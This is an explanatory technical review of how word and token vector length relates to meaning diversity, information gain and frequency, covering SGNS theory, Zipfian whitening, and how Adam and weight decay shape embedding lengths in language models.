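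Nagata and colleagues argue that the measure works for infrequent words because the length of the mean vector hardly changes after about five occurrences. But any running average changes less as items are added, since each new item has less weight. If the squared length is 0.5 in the long run, its expected value after five independent occurrences is still 0.6. In one of their main examples, *near* had a wider range among native speakers, who used it 11 times, than among learners, who used it 267 times. This bias can't explain that result, because it lengthens the mean vector in the smaller sample, which makes the range look narrower. One of the 11 native uses meant "almost", a sense the learners never used.

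### Senses, contexts and frequency

A word with only one meaning can still have a short mean vector if it appears in diverse contexts. *Discriminative Topic Mining via Category-Name Guided Text Embedding* (2019) introduces a method that learns a concentration for each word along with its vector. In the paper's example, *food* should have a lower concentration than *seafood* because it is more general and appears in more diverse contexts.

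Frequency is harder to separate from number of meanings, because common words tend to have more meanings. George Zipf described this as a power law in 1945, and later researchers tested it by counting the senses listed in dictionaries. Nagata and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *A New Formulation of Zipf's Meaning-Frequency Law through Contextual Diversity*, object that these counts vary between dictionaries and ignore how often people use each sense. They instead measure contextual diversity with 1/κ, and treat every new context as a slightly different meaning.

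With this measure they found the power law in English and Japanese corpora, and in 27 Bible corpora in 24 languages. In the Bible corpora the average exponent was 0.043, so a word ten times as common has about 10% higher diversity. The average R² was 0.85, but the lines were fitted to averages over groups of 100 words with similar frequency ranks, which hides differences between individual words. Since the definition counts any variation in context as variation in meaning, we can't tell from this result how much of the diversity comes from separate senses.

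1/κ can increase with frequency for reasons unrelated to meaning. If a word's vectors pointed in random directions, the length of their mean would shrink as one over the square root of the number of occurrences, and 1/κ would follow a power law with an exponent of about 0.5. The result also depends on the model. Nagata and Tanaka-Ishii did not find the law in small models, and next-token models needed about 14 times as many parameters as masked models to show it. Nagata, Imaizumi and colleagues (2026) report in a Japanese follow-up, *意味と頻度の関係から探求する言語モデルの特性*, that large models also depart from the law.

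Labelling the sense of each occurrence would let us separate polysemy from other variation. The variance of a word's hidden states equals the average variance within each sense, which comes from varied contexts, plus the variance between the senses' means, which comes from polysemy. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira use the same decomposition to separate variation within tokens from variation between them, but they do not apply it to the senses of a single word. Without sense labels, the larger variance of *department* compared with *winked* could come from separate senses, more varied contexts for one sense, or both.

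## Does a vector's length measure how informative a word is?

In a well-trained SGNS model, the squared length of a common word's vector increases almost linearly with the word's information gain, so a longer vector indicates a more informative word. Oyama and colleagues derived this relation from the training objective and tested it on several sets of vectors. The evidence is weaker for rare words because having few examples inflates their measured information gain. The relation is also looser for hidden states in language models.

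Information gain also provides a second explanation for why varied contexts shorten a vector. If a word appears in many kinds of context, its neighbours resemble the corpus as a whole, so seeing the word hardly changes which words to expect around it.

### A worked example of information gain

Suppose a language has only three words, with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the corpus. Near one of these words, the shares are instead 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The information gain of that word is

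$$0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.5}+0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.3}+0.8\log\frac{0.8}{0.2}\approx 0.84$$

The gain is in nats because the logarithms are natural. Most of it comes from the last term, since the third word is four times as common here as in the whole corpus. If the shares near the word were 0.45, 0.33 and 0.22, the gain would be only 0.005 nats.

Oyama and colleagues computed the gains of real words in text8, an English corpus of 17 million tokens. *The*, *in* and *and* had the lowest gains, at 0.04 nats each. Among words used at least ten times, *rajonas* (Lithuanian for "district") had the highest gain, at 11.31 nats, and *dicrostonyx* (a genus of lemmings) had 10.31.

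### From the training objective to vector length

The derivation starts from an SGNS model that has learned its task perfectly, with *k* noise words from the distribution *P*ₙ for each real neighbour. Among all the times that it sees word *w* paired with word *c*, some fraction are real, and the model's output should equal that fraction:

$$\sigma(\mathbf{v}'_c\cdot\mathbf{v}_w)=\frac{p(c\mid w)}{p(c\mid w)+k\,P_n(c)}$$

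Here *p*(*c* | *w*) is the share of *c* among the neighbours of *w*. Solving for it gives

$$p(c\mid w)=k\,P_n(c)\,e^{\mathbf{v}'_c\cdot\mathbf{v}_w}$$

The dot product is therefore the logarithm of how much more common *c* is near *w* than in the noise, minus log *k*. With five noise words, a neighbour 40 times as common near *w* as in the noise needs a dot product of log(40/5), or about 2.1. A neighbour equally common in both needs −log 5, or about −1.6. So even a word that gives no information about its neighbours must have a vector longer than zero.

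The next step is to let any vector **v** define a distribution over neighbours, whether or not it belongs to a word:

$$p(c\mid\mathbf{v})=P_n(c)\,\exp\big(\mathbf{v}'_c\cdot\mathbf{v}-\psi(\mathbf{v})\big)$$

The function ψ(**v**) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Statisticians call a set of distributions of this form an exponential family. The first derivative of ψ is the average context vector **v′** under the distribution. The second derivative is the covariance matrix *G*, which measures how much the context vectors vary around that average in each direction.

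Now compare the distributions of two vectors, **v**₁ and **v**₂. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between them is zero when the vectors are equal and cannot be negative, so it has a minimum there and its slope is zero. The first term that remains in a Taylor expansion is the quadratic one:

$$2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\approx(\mathbf{v}_1-\mathbf{v}_2)^\top G\,(\mathbf{v}_1-\mathbf{v}_2)$$

This is a squared distance in which *G* sets the weight of each direction. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) applies the same expansion to whole language models, representing each model as a point so that the squared distance between two points approximates twice the divergence between the models.

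To get the information gain of a word, we set **v**₁ to the word's vector and **v**₂ to a vector **v**₀ that reproduces the unigram distribution. Oyama and colleagues assume that such a vector exists. Training does not produce it, so they estimate it by **v̄**, the average of all word vectors weighted by frequency. They use this average because the unigram distribution is itself the frequency-weighted average of all the words' neighbour distributions.

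The average of the vectors may not exactly match the average of the distributions, because the formula contains an exponential. A proof in the paper shows that the error is small compared with the main term if the vectors have many entries that vary independently. The relative error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of entries, so it would be about 6% for 300 entries if the constants in the formula are close to 1.

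The last step absorbs *G* into the vector. If

$$\tilde{\mathbf{v}}_w=G^{1/2}(\mathbf{v}_w-\bar{\mathbf{v}})$$

then twice the information gain of *w* is approximately ‖**ṽ**_w‖², the squared length of the transformed vector. Subtracting **v̄** removes the part that even uninformative words share. Multiplying by the square root of *G* stretches the directions in which context vectors differ a lot and shrinks those in which they hardly differ. This makes sense because a component that has the same dot product with every context vector does not affect the probabilities.

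Strictly, the theory is about a transformed vector, so the length of the raw vector should follow information gain only if **v̄** is short and *G* is similar in all directions.

### Can the formula hold for rare words?

The expansion drops all terms beyond the second order, so it is accurate only for vectors close to **v**₀. An example with one-dimensional vectors shows how quickly it can fail. Suppose there are two possible neighbours, equally common in the corpus and the noise, with context vectors 1 and −1. Then **v**₀ is 0 and *G* is 1, so the predicted gain is half the squared length of the word's vector.

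| Length of word vector | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.60 |

The predicted gain has no upper limit, but the actual gain can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69, because a word here can at most rule out one of two equally likely neighbours.

The formula can also underestimate the gain. Suppose one neighbour has a share of 1% and a context vector of 1, while every other neighbour has a context vector of 0. A word vector of 3 raises that neighbour's share to about 17%. The actual gain is 0.33 nats, but the formula gives 0.045.

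For the rarest words in text8, the differences are far larger. Information gain is an average of log ratios, so a gain of 10 nats means a word's neighbours are typically about 22,000 times as common near it as in the corpus. The expansion assumes log ratios well below 1, so a straight line at the top of the range would be an empirical finding that the theory does not predict.

The exact formula for the divergence does imply a weaker claim, that the gain never falls as a vector moves away from **v**₀ in a fixed direction, however far it goes. A greater distance from **v**₀ therefore means a more informative word, but only among words whose vectors differ from **v**₀ in the same direction, which is rare for two different words.

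### Tests on trained word vectors

Oyama and colleagues trained SGNS vectors with 300 entries on text8, passing through the corpus 100 times with five noise words per real neighbour. They computed information gain separately from the same text, by counting the words within ten positions on either side of each word.

Among the 1,820 words with more than 1,000 uses, the squared length of the raw vectors had a nearly linear relation to information gain, with an R² of 0.831. Oyama and colleagues plotted about 47,000 words, but most were rare, and they left these out of the fit because their values were unstable. The fit therefore provides little evidence about the words for which the expansion is most doubtful.

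Information gain explained the lengths better than two simpler measures, the entropy of the word's neighbour distribution and the word's self-information (the negative logarithm of its share of the corpus). Each of these had an R² of about 0.4. Among these common words, length therefore reflects more than frequency.

The theory also predicts a slope of 1 between the squared length of the transformed vector and twice the gain. For raw vectors the slope was 0.048. When Oyama and colleagues applied *G* and replaced **v**₀ with the average vector of *the*, *of* and *and*, the slope was 0.909. Using **v̄** instead gave 1.384. The change from 0.048 to around 1 is good support for the derivation, because no parameter was adjusted to the gains. But the theory predicts the scale only roughly, since the choice of centre alone changes the slope by half.

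Training on 2.4 billion tokens from Wikipedia gave a similar result after 100 passes. After ten passes, the linear relation did not appear, and words used fewer than 100 times had short vectors. Oyama and colleagues attribute this to unfinished training and suggest that it also explains the rising part of the rise-and-fall curve. This would help reconcile the theory with Wilson and Schakel's experiment, in which common copies of a word had longer vectors than rare copies with the same contexts. In a perfectly trained model with unlimited text, all the copies would have the same information gain and so the same transformed length.

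Few people train word vectors for 100 passes. Oyama and colleagues found the linear relation in two ready-made sets, a fastText set trained for five passes and an SGNS set trained for two, but they only tested words that appear at least 10,000 times in Wikipedia. In such sets, the length of a rare word's vector may reflect how far training had progressed as much as how informative the word is.

### Why rare words look informative

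Even with perfect training, the measured gain is unreliable for rare words, because a small sample of neighbours never matches the corpus exactly. Suppose a word in the three-word language has random neighbours, so its true gain is zero. If the corpus contains only one neighbour of this word, that neighbour's observed share is 100%, and the measured gain averages 1.03 nats, more than the 0.84 of the informative word in the first example. The average error falls to about 0.1 with ten neighbours and about 0.01 with 100.

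In text8 the error is much larger, because a word with ten uses has only 200 neighbours, drawn from a vocabulary of 254,000 words. Counts are also whole numbers, so a neighbour expected to appear 0.02 times near a word appears either not at all or far too often. Rare words probably are more informative on average, but Oyama and colleagues attribute a large part of the trend to this error, particularly for the rarest words.

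To estimate the error, they shuffled all the words in the corpus at random and measured information gain again. Shuffling keeps each word's frequency but destroys any link to its neighbours, so any remaining gain must come from sampling. They subtracted the average gain over ten shuffles from the original gain.

Doing the same for vector lengths would have taken too much computation, because it meant training a new model on every shuffled corpus. Instead, they grouped words by frequency, with at least 50 words in each group, and subtracted the 3rd percentile of squared length in each group from the squared length of every word in that group.

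The shortcut treats the least informative words at each frequency as if they had no information. This is reasonable if some words at every frequency have almost random neighbours. If all the words at some frequency are somewhat informative, the shortcut also removes part of the real signal. It can therefore show which of two equally common words is more informative, but is less suited to showing how much more informative rare words are than common ones.

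### Proper nouns and general terms

One test of the correction is whether it helps separate proper nouns from other words, since a name usually appears in fewer kinds of context than a verb. Oyama and colleagues compared 10,561 proper nouns with 4,771 verbs and 2,695 adjectives, all from text8. They scored each measure by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen proper noun ranks as more informative than a randomly chosen word of the other kind. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

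| Measure | Against verbs: raw | Corrected | Against adjectives: raw | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared length | 0.656 | 0.842 | 0.626 | 0.728 |
| Information gain | 0.651 | 0.826 | 0.613 | 0.699 |
| Entropy of neighbours | 0.582 | 0.715 | 0.581 | 0.645 |

Length did slightly better than information gain, both before and after the correction. The labels were rough because the corpus has no capital letters, so words such as *storm* and *haven* counted as proper nouns. These words tended to have low information gain, so cleaner labels might have raised the scores.

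The second test was to pick the more general word, or hypernym, from a pair such as *cat* and *munchkin* (a breed of cat). General words should be less informative, so the rule was to choose the word with the lower score. General words are usually more common too, so choosing the more common word is also often right. Oyama and colleagues therefore measured accuracy separately for pairs in which the general word was more common and pairs in which it was rarer, then averaged the two accuracies.

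| Measure | General word more common | General word rarer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Raw squared length | 94.1% | 24.9% | 59.5% |
| Raw information gain | 96.5% | 17.8% | 57.2% |
| Corrected squared length | 75.9% | 61.8% | 68.8% |
| Corrected information gain | 65.9% | 62.9% | 64.4% |

Raw length mostly gave the same answer as frequency, and it was wrong on about three quarters of the pairs in which the general word was rarer. After the correction, length did better than chance on both kinds of pair and had the highest average of any measure in the study. The best uncorrected measure, which compares the entropies of each word's typical neighbours, averaged 62.8%.

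The improvement depends on giving both kinds of pair equal weight. The general word was more common in about two thirds of the 8,158 pairs. If every pair counts equally, the published figures imply an accuracy of 71.7% for raw length, 70.4% for corrected length and 67.5% for frequency alone. The correction helps show whether length contains information beyond frequency, but in a task where frequency is a helpful clue, removing it can lose as much accuracy as it gains.

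### Keywords

Oyama and colleagues also tested whether information gain matches what people consider important in a text. They used 15 collections of documents with keywords chosen by people, and treated each document as its own corpus. They ranked the words in each document by information gain multiplied by the number of times the word occurs. This product is half of a standard statistic for testing whether a word's neighbours differ from the rest of the text.

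The ranking beat frequency in 10 of the 15 collections. In one collection of 30 articles, it scored 36.9 out of 100 for placing a keyword near the top of the list, compared with 15.9 for frequency. But frequency did better in all three collections of abstracts (21.2 against 12.8 in one of them), perhaps because an abstract has too few words for reliable counts of neighbours. These results support information gain as a measure of importance. They support vector length only indirectly, because length can't be tested on single documents, which are far too short to train vectors on.

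### Hidden states in language models

Oyama and colleagues apply the same derivation to the hidden state that enters a language model's unembedding. In the softmax formula, each token's bias, if there is one, replaces the noise distribution.

Information gain now describes a position in a text, and measures how far the model's prediction there is from the unigram distribution. This gain differs from the model's confidence. Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024) report in *Zipfian Whitening* that *the* makes up about 5.9% of English text and *isotropy* about 0.0000035%. Suppose a model gives one of these words a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest among all other words in proportion to their frequency. The model is about equally confident whichever word it predicts, but the gain is 2.2 nats for *the* and 15.1 nats for *isotropy*.

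The theory relates information gain to the distance from **v**₀. After the final normalization, hidden states have roughly equal lengths, so this distance depends mostly on their angle to **v**₀ rather than their length.

Oyama and colleagues ran 2,000 sentences through BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Meta's Llama 2. They were not sure that any vector in these models reproduces the unigram distribution, so their reference was the hidden state whose prediction came closest to it. They then compared each hidden state's squared distance from the reference with the divergence between the two states' predictions.

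| Model | R², raw | R², transformed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.183 | 0.003 |
| RoBERTa | 0.557 | 0.196 |
| GPT-2 | 0.054 | 0.431 |
| Llama 2 | 0.112 | 0.127 |

The best of these values is well below the 0.831 for SGNS. In theory, the transformed vectors should fit better than the raw ones, but for BERT and RoBERTa they fit worse. Oyama and colleagues still conclude that the relation holds approximately, and report correlations between 0.81 and 0.98. But they computed these correlations without subtracting the means, which can easily give a high value for any two quantities that are always positive. For BERT's transformed vectors, the correlation was 0.898 even though the R² was practically zero. The extension is mathematically sound for small differences, but the measurements support it only weakly.

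Later work makes one of the assumptions more plausible. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) reports that a single direction in a language model's unembedding closely reproduces the unigram distribution. The match develops within a few hundred training steps and appears in several model families. A vector of the right length along that direction could serve as **v**₀, which would allow a closer test of the theory than a reference state picked from a sample of sentences.

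*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) measured information gain for 16 categories of words in Llama 3.2-1B, a newer and smaller model. Words with more specific meanings or lower frequency generally had higher gains, as they did in text8. This does not by itself show whether those words have longer vectors.

### Networks that encode whole sentences

Kurita, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words*, extend the argument to networks that turn a sentence into a single vector. Contrastive training pulls the vectors of matching sentences together and pushes those of random pairs apart. This resembles SGNS, with matching sentences in place of real neighbours and random sentences in place of noise. They show that a lower bound on the training objective has the SGNS form, so half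 the squared length of an input word vector should approximate the word's information gain. The proof assumes that the network compares sentences by dot product, although many use cosine similarity, and leaves out the effect of context on each word.

The experiments by Kurita and colleagues compared information gain with each word's estimated contribution to the sentence vector, not with vector length. The estimates came from a method called Integrated Gradients. For a version of BERT, the R² rose from 0.00 before contrastive training to 0.32 after it. A word's rarity alone gave a higher R², 0.38, so the result doesn't show that contributions track information gain in particular. With SHAP, another estimation method, the R² for the same trained network was only 0.01, though Kurita and colleagues note that critics often consider SHAP unreliable.

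### Zipfian whitening

According to Yokoi and colleagues, whether frequent words get longer or shorter vectors depends on whether the model has a separate term for frequency. They compare two formulas for the probability of a word *w* in a context *c*:

$$p(w\mid c)\propto e^{\mathbf{v}_w\cdot\mathbf{v}'_c}\qquad\text{or}\qquad p(w\mid c)\propto p(w)\,e^{\mathbf{v}_w\cdot\mathbf{v}'_c}$$

In the first formula, the vectors themselves have to make common words more probable. Arora and colleagues' model has this form, and its longer vectors belong to more common words. In the second formula, the factor *p*(*w*) already accounts for frequency, so the vectors only have to express how the context changes a word's probability. SGNS is close to this form because its noise words serve the same purpose as *p*(*w*), and its longer vectors belong to more informative words. Yokoi and colleagues place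 the usual softmax training of language models under the first formula. Their classification concerns the lengths of output token vectors, not the hidden states in the experiments with BERT and the other models.

They also restate the link between length and information gain for the second formula. Their version reverses the divergence, measuring from the unigram distribution to the distribution of the word's neighbours, and uses a different weighting matrix for each word. The two directions agree for small differences, and even in the three-word example they give 0.86 and 0.84 nats. They can differ greatly for rare words, because the reversed divergence is infinite if some word in the corpus never appears near the rare word. The theorem also assumes that a word has the same vector as centre and as neighbour, which is not true of SGNS.

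Zipfian whitening moves existing vectors towards the second formula. It is named after Zipf's law, which describes how unevenly word frequencies are distributed. The method subtracts the frequency-weighted average from every vector, then rescales the space so that the frequency-weighted variance is the same in all directions. Ordinary whitening follows the same steps but gives every word equal weight.

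The weighting has a large effect on length. Suppose a language has only two words, and each word's vector is a single number. The common word has the vector 2 and accounts for 90% of word occurrences, while the rare word has the vector 4 and accounts for 10%. The ordinary average is 3, and after subtracting it both vectors have length 1. Subtracting the weighted average of 2.2 instead gives the common word a length of 0.2 and the rare word a length of 1.8.

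Yokoi and colleagues tested Zipfian whitening on STS-B, a benchmark in which people rated how similar two sentences are. Each sentence vector was the sum of its word vectors, so longer word vectors had more influence. With GloVe vectors, the rank correlation with the ratings (times 100) was 46.2 before any processing, 52.2 after ordinary whitening and 66.9 after Zipfian whitening.

In a further experiment, Yokoi and colleagues separated the effect of length from that of direction. They kept the directions of the vectors from ordinary whitening but replaced their lengths with those from Zipfian whitening. On a slightly different measure, this raised the score from 53.2 to 64.8, while full Zipfian whitening raised it to 70.2. The change in lengths alone therefore accounted for about two thirds of the improvement.

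This is good evidence that the new lengths are useful, but not that they measure information gain. Yokoi and colleagues compared the lengths of the 500 most frequent words with self-information, which depends only on frequency. Their method also receives each word's frequency as an input. They acknowledge that their analysis ignores terms beyond the second order, and that they have not shown that whitening turns a model of the first kind into one of the second kind.

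## Why does training link vector length to word frequency?

In a language model, a token's frequency determines how often training pulls its output vector towards a hidden state and how often it pushes the vector away. These updates make vector length depend on frequency, but common tokens can end up with either longer or shorter vectors than rare ones. In one set of experiments, changing only the optimizer for the token vectors reversed the relation.

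### Pulls and pushes on an output vector

Training lowers the loss −log *p*ₜ, where *t* is the token that actually comes next. Let **h** be the last hidden state after the final normalization and **u**ᵢ the output vector of token *i*, so that the token's logit is *z*ᵢ = **u**ᵢ · **h**. The loss is then

$$L=-z_t+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative of *L* with respect to *z*ᵢ is *p*ᵢ, minus 1 if *i* is the target. The derivative of *z*ᵢ with respect to **u**ᵢ is **h**. Multiplying the two gives

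$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{u}_i}=\begin{cases}(p_i-1)\,\mathbf{h} & \text{if } i=t\\ p_i\,\mathbf{h} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Gradient descent moves each vector a small step against its gradient. The target's vector moves towards **h**, and every other vector moves away from **h** in proportion to its token's probability. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the second is the target. Their vectors move by −0.67**h**, +0.76**h** and −0.09**h**, each multiplied by the learning rate. For any prediction, the moves add up to zero because the probabilities sum to 1.

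Whether a pull or a push lengthens a vector depends on the sign of its logit *z*. With a small learning rate η, a pull changes the squared length of the target's vector by about 2η(1 − *p*)*z*, and a push changes that of any other vector by about −2η*pz*. A pull therefore lengthens a vector when *z* is positive and shortens it when *z* is negative, while a push does the opposite. Once a rare token's logits are negative, further pushes lengthen its vector.

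The effect of frequency is easiest to see at the start of training, when the model gives every token about the same probability, or 0.00002 with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The table adds up the sizes of the pulls and pushes over a million positions, in multiples of one hidden state.

| Token's share of the text | Total pull | Total push |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 20 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 20 | 20 |
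| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 20 |

At first, training pushes every token's vector away from the hidden states by about the same total amount, but pulls it towards them in proportion to the token's frequency. The hidden states usually have a non-zero average, so the vectors of tokens more common than 1 in 50,000 start by moving towards this average, while those of rarer tokens move away from it.

As the model learns how rare a token is, it assigns the token a lower probability and the two totals even out. After that, the vector moves only if the token occurs in different contexts from those where the model predicts it. The pulls on a common token also come from many kinds of context, so they partly cancel.

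### Why rare tokens drift together

If a token never occurs in the training data, training only pushes its vector away from the hidden states. *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2019) studies this case with all other parameters fixed. If some direction has a negative dot product with every hidden state, moving the token's vector further in that direction always lowers the loss, so the best vector is infinitely long. For example, the direction (−1, 0) has a negative dot product with each of the hidden states (1, 2), (1, −3) and (1, 0.5). Such a direction exists exactly when no weighted average of the hidden states is zero. Gao and colleagues argue that this condition almost certainly holds in practice for models with layer normalization.

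In practice, vectors stay finite partly because each push is proportional to the word's predicted probability, and each push lowers that probability, so later pushes are smaller. With plain gradient descent and a single fixed hidden state, once many steps have been taken, taking ten times as many lowers the logit by only another 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10).

A rare token is missing from most of the corpus, and on that text the loss has the same form as for a token that never occurs. Nearly all the text that lacks one rare token also lacks a second one, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the two tokens' best vectors lie close together. The proof requires a loss with a single, well-defined minimum, which a penalty on vector length can provide.

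In a transformer trained to translate English into German, almost every pair of word vectors had a positive cosine, and the vectors formed a narrow cone. Researchers call this pattern representation degeneration. Word2vec vectors instead spread out around the origin. This is evidence only about direction, because a narrow cone can contain both long and short vectors.

Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, tested whether rare tokens cause the problem. They trained a six-layer transformer on Wikipedia articles and kept the vectors of the rarest 20% of tokens fixed at their starting values. To measure how evenly the vectors spread, they summed exp(**a** · **u**ᵢ) over all token vectors **u**ᵢ for each direction **a** in a set, then divided the smallest sum by the largest. This ratio is 1 if the spread is perfectly even. Freezing the rare tokens raised it from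 0.29 to 0.74 for the whole vocabulary. Predictions of frequent tokens improved slightly, but predictions of rare tokens, whose vectors were not trained, became much worse.

They then separated the pushes on a rare token by whether the next token was also rare. Removing only the pushes from contexts where it was rare hardly changed the spread, with a ratio of 0.32. Most of the damage to the spread came from contexts where the next token was not rare. In a further experiment, a method that weakens these pushes raised the ratio from 0.38 to 0.81 and cut the perplexity of rare tokens from 439 to 75. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. The overall perplexity stayed at 15.51 because rare tokens make up so little of the text.

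### How Adam reverses the relation

The pushes at each position add up to zero, so they alone can't explain why the whole vocabulary moves in one direction. Under plain gradient descent (SGD), the average of all output vectors stays where it started. In *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) trace the common shift to Adam, the most widely used optimizer for large language models.

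Adam divides each update by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, called the second moment. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that a token's second moment is roughly proportional to its share of the text, with an average R² of 0.85. If one token is 10,000 times rarer than another, its vector therefore moves about 100 times as far for the same gradient.

Suppose SGD would move a common token's vector by +1 along **h** and two rare tokens' vectors by −0.5 each. These moves sum to zero. If Adam makes the rare tokens' moves ten times as large, the sum becomes 1 − 5 − 5 = −9, and the average vector moves away from **h**.

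To test this explanation, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk replaced each token's second moment with the average over the vocabulary, a method they call Coupled Adam. All parameters other than the token vectors used standard Adam. They trained GPT-2-style models with 125 to 760 million parameters on 5 to 20 billion tokens, and repeated every run three times. They also tried SGD for the token vectors of the smallest model.

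| Optimizer for token vectors | Correlation of length with token's share | Length of mean vector, relative to average length |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Adam | −0.47 to −0.66 | 0.63 to 0.82 |
| Coupled Adam | 0.77 to 0.87 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| SGD | 0.71 to 0.76 | 0.01 to 0.02 |

The correlation reversed in the same way in models with 1.3 and 2.6 billion parameters, from between −0.41 and −0.52 with standard Adam to between 0.69 and 0.74 with Coupled Adam. Since the text and architecture were the same, this is strong evidence that neither determines the sign by itself. However, the correlation uses each token's raw share of the text, so a few extremely common tokens strongly influence it. A negative value is therefore compatible with the curve in OLMo-1B's output vectors, where length falls only among the most frequent tokens.

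Adding the same vector to every output vector can reverse the relation between length and frequency without changing any prediction. Suppose output vectors have a single entry, which is 2 for a common token and −1 for a rare one. The common token has the longer vector. Subtracting 3 from every output vector changes these entries to −1 and −4, so the rare token's vector is now four times as long as the common token's. Every logit changes by the same amount, so softmax gives the same probabilities.

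In *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) keep logits from growing too large by subtracting the mean output vector from all output vectors after every training step. This leaves the probabilities, loss and gradients unchanged, so part of an output vector's raw length is arbitrary. That part can be large with standard Adam. In the small models, the mean vector's length was more than 60% of the average length of a token vector. Researchers who compare the output vectors of two models should therefore subtract the mean first.

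Other recent measurements fit the Adam explanation. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) reports a rank correlation of −0.63 between a token's count and the variance of its vector's entries. If the entries average to about zero, this variance is proportional to squared length, so rarer tokens tend to have longer vectors. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) reports that a word's vector changes less per occurrence when the word is common. Adam would produce this pattern because its second moments are larger for common tokens.

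*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* proposes a different causal order, in which the vectors of frequent tokens can vary only to a limited extent because they are short. Coupled Adam would help distinguish the two explanations, because it removes the differences in step size and also makes the vectors of frequent tokens longer.

### Input vectors and weight decay

An input vector gets a gradient only when its token appears in the text being processed, so a rare token's input vector moves little. *Optimal Embedding Learning Rate in LLMs* (2025) shows in a simplified model that, with very large batches, an input vector's gradient is proportional to its token's frequency.

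The final length of a rare word's vector can depend heavily on its starting length. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* found that less frequent words kept a stronger connection to their random starting vectors at the end of training. If the starting vectors are close to zero, as in the standard word2vec code, rare words tend to have short vectors. This fits Oyama and colleagues' suggestion that unfinished training explains the rising part of the word2vec curve. In OLMo-1B, by contrast, the random starting values already give input vectors an ordinary length.

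Weight decay changes this by shrinking all the weights it covers a little at every step. In AdamW, the version of Adam that most language models use, each step multiplies a vector by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. If a vector **v** gets no gradient for *T* steps, its length becomes

$$\|\mathbf{v}_T\|=\|\mathbf{v}_0\|\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\eta_t\lambda)$$

With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step removes 0.003% of the vector's length. After 100,000 steps, about 5% of the starting length remains (0.99997^100,000 ≈ 0.05). If the learning rate falls during training and averages half that value, about 22% remains.

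At the constant rate, a vector loses half its length in about 23,000 steps. Suppose each step uses 4 million tokens of text. A token that makes up one billionth of the text would then appear about once every 250 steps, and its vector would shrink by less than 1% between appearances. Decay therefore has a much larger effect on tokens that never occur than on rare ones.

In *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked the formula on OLMoE, an open model trained on 5.13 trillion tokens. The model had 251 input vectors of almost zero length, and none of their tokens appeared in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training text. Of these, 250 had lengths between 3.23 and 3.50 × 10⁻¹², close to what the formula predicts from the model's learning rates. Tokens that did appear in the sample had lengths between 0.11 and 0.60,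 a gap large enough to let researchers search for unseen tokens by length.

Output vectors don't collapse this way, because even a token that never occurs gets pushes that counteract the decay. Liu and colleagues examined 979 tokens with input vectors near zero, and 92% of them had output vectors at least 0.3 times as long as the median for their vocabulary.

Tying the input and output vectors, so that the model uses one matrix for both, gives the input vectors the same protection. In a survey of 291 published models, Liu and colleagues found that 67 of the 190 with separate matrices had near-zero input vectors for tokens that ordinary text can produce. They found no such vectors in the 101 with tied vectors.

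The output side also has more influence on the rest of a tied matrix. Lopardo and colleagues found that it accounted for about 70% of the total gradient norm in a tied OLMo-1B over the first 1,000 steps. After they fitted a linear map between the matrices, the tied vectors had an average cosine of 0.72 with separately trained output vectors and 0.53 with separately trained input vectors. Multiplying the input gradients by five made the tied matrix only slightly more like an input matrix. The output side's greater influence explains why the lengths in OLMo-1B's tied matrix follow the same curve as those of its output vectors.

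Some developers now exclude token vectors from weight decay. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on the OLMo 2 models, describes how decay gradually shrank the token vectors and enlarged the gradients. The derivative of LayerNorm is inversely proportional to the length of its input, so short token vectors can produce large gradients in the early layers. The developers turned off decay for token vectors, and their lengths then settled. Without decay, the input vector of a token that never appears in training keeps its random starting length.

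Weight decay can also affect rare tokens through the rest of the model. *The Fair Language Model Paradox* (2024) found that stronger decay made predictions of low-frequency tokens considerably worse while hardly affecting high-frequency ones. This effect was mostly hidden in the average loss. This comparison of losses doesn't show that shorter vectors caused the difference.

### Frequency in the prediction head's bias

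Vector length need not reflect frequency if another parameter already does. Some models add a number *b*ᵢ, called an output bias, to each token's logit. The gradient of the loss with respect to *b*ᵢ is *p*ᵢ − 1 when the token is the target and *p*ᵢ otherwise. These gradients sum to zero over the corpus when the token's average predicted probability equals its share of the text. The bias can therefore raise a frequent token's probability in every context without changing its vector.

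GPT-2 has no output bias, but its final LayerNorm adds a learned shift β to every hidden state. This adds the same amount, β · **u**ᵢ, to token i's logit in every context. β has far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens, so it can't adjust every logit independently, but it can raise the logits of all tokens whose vectors point in roughly the same direction as β.

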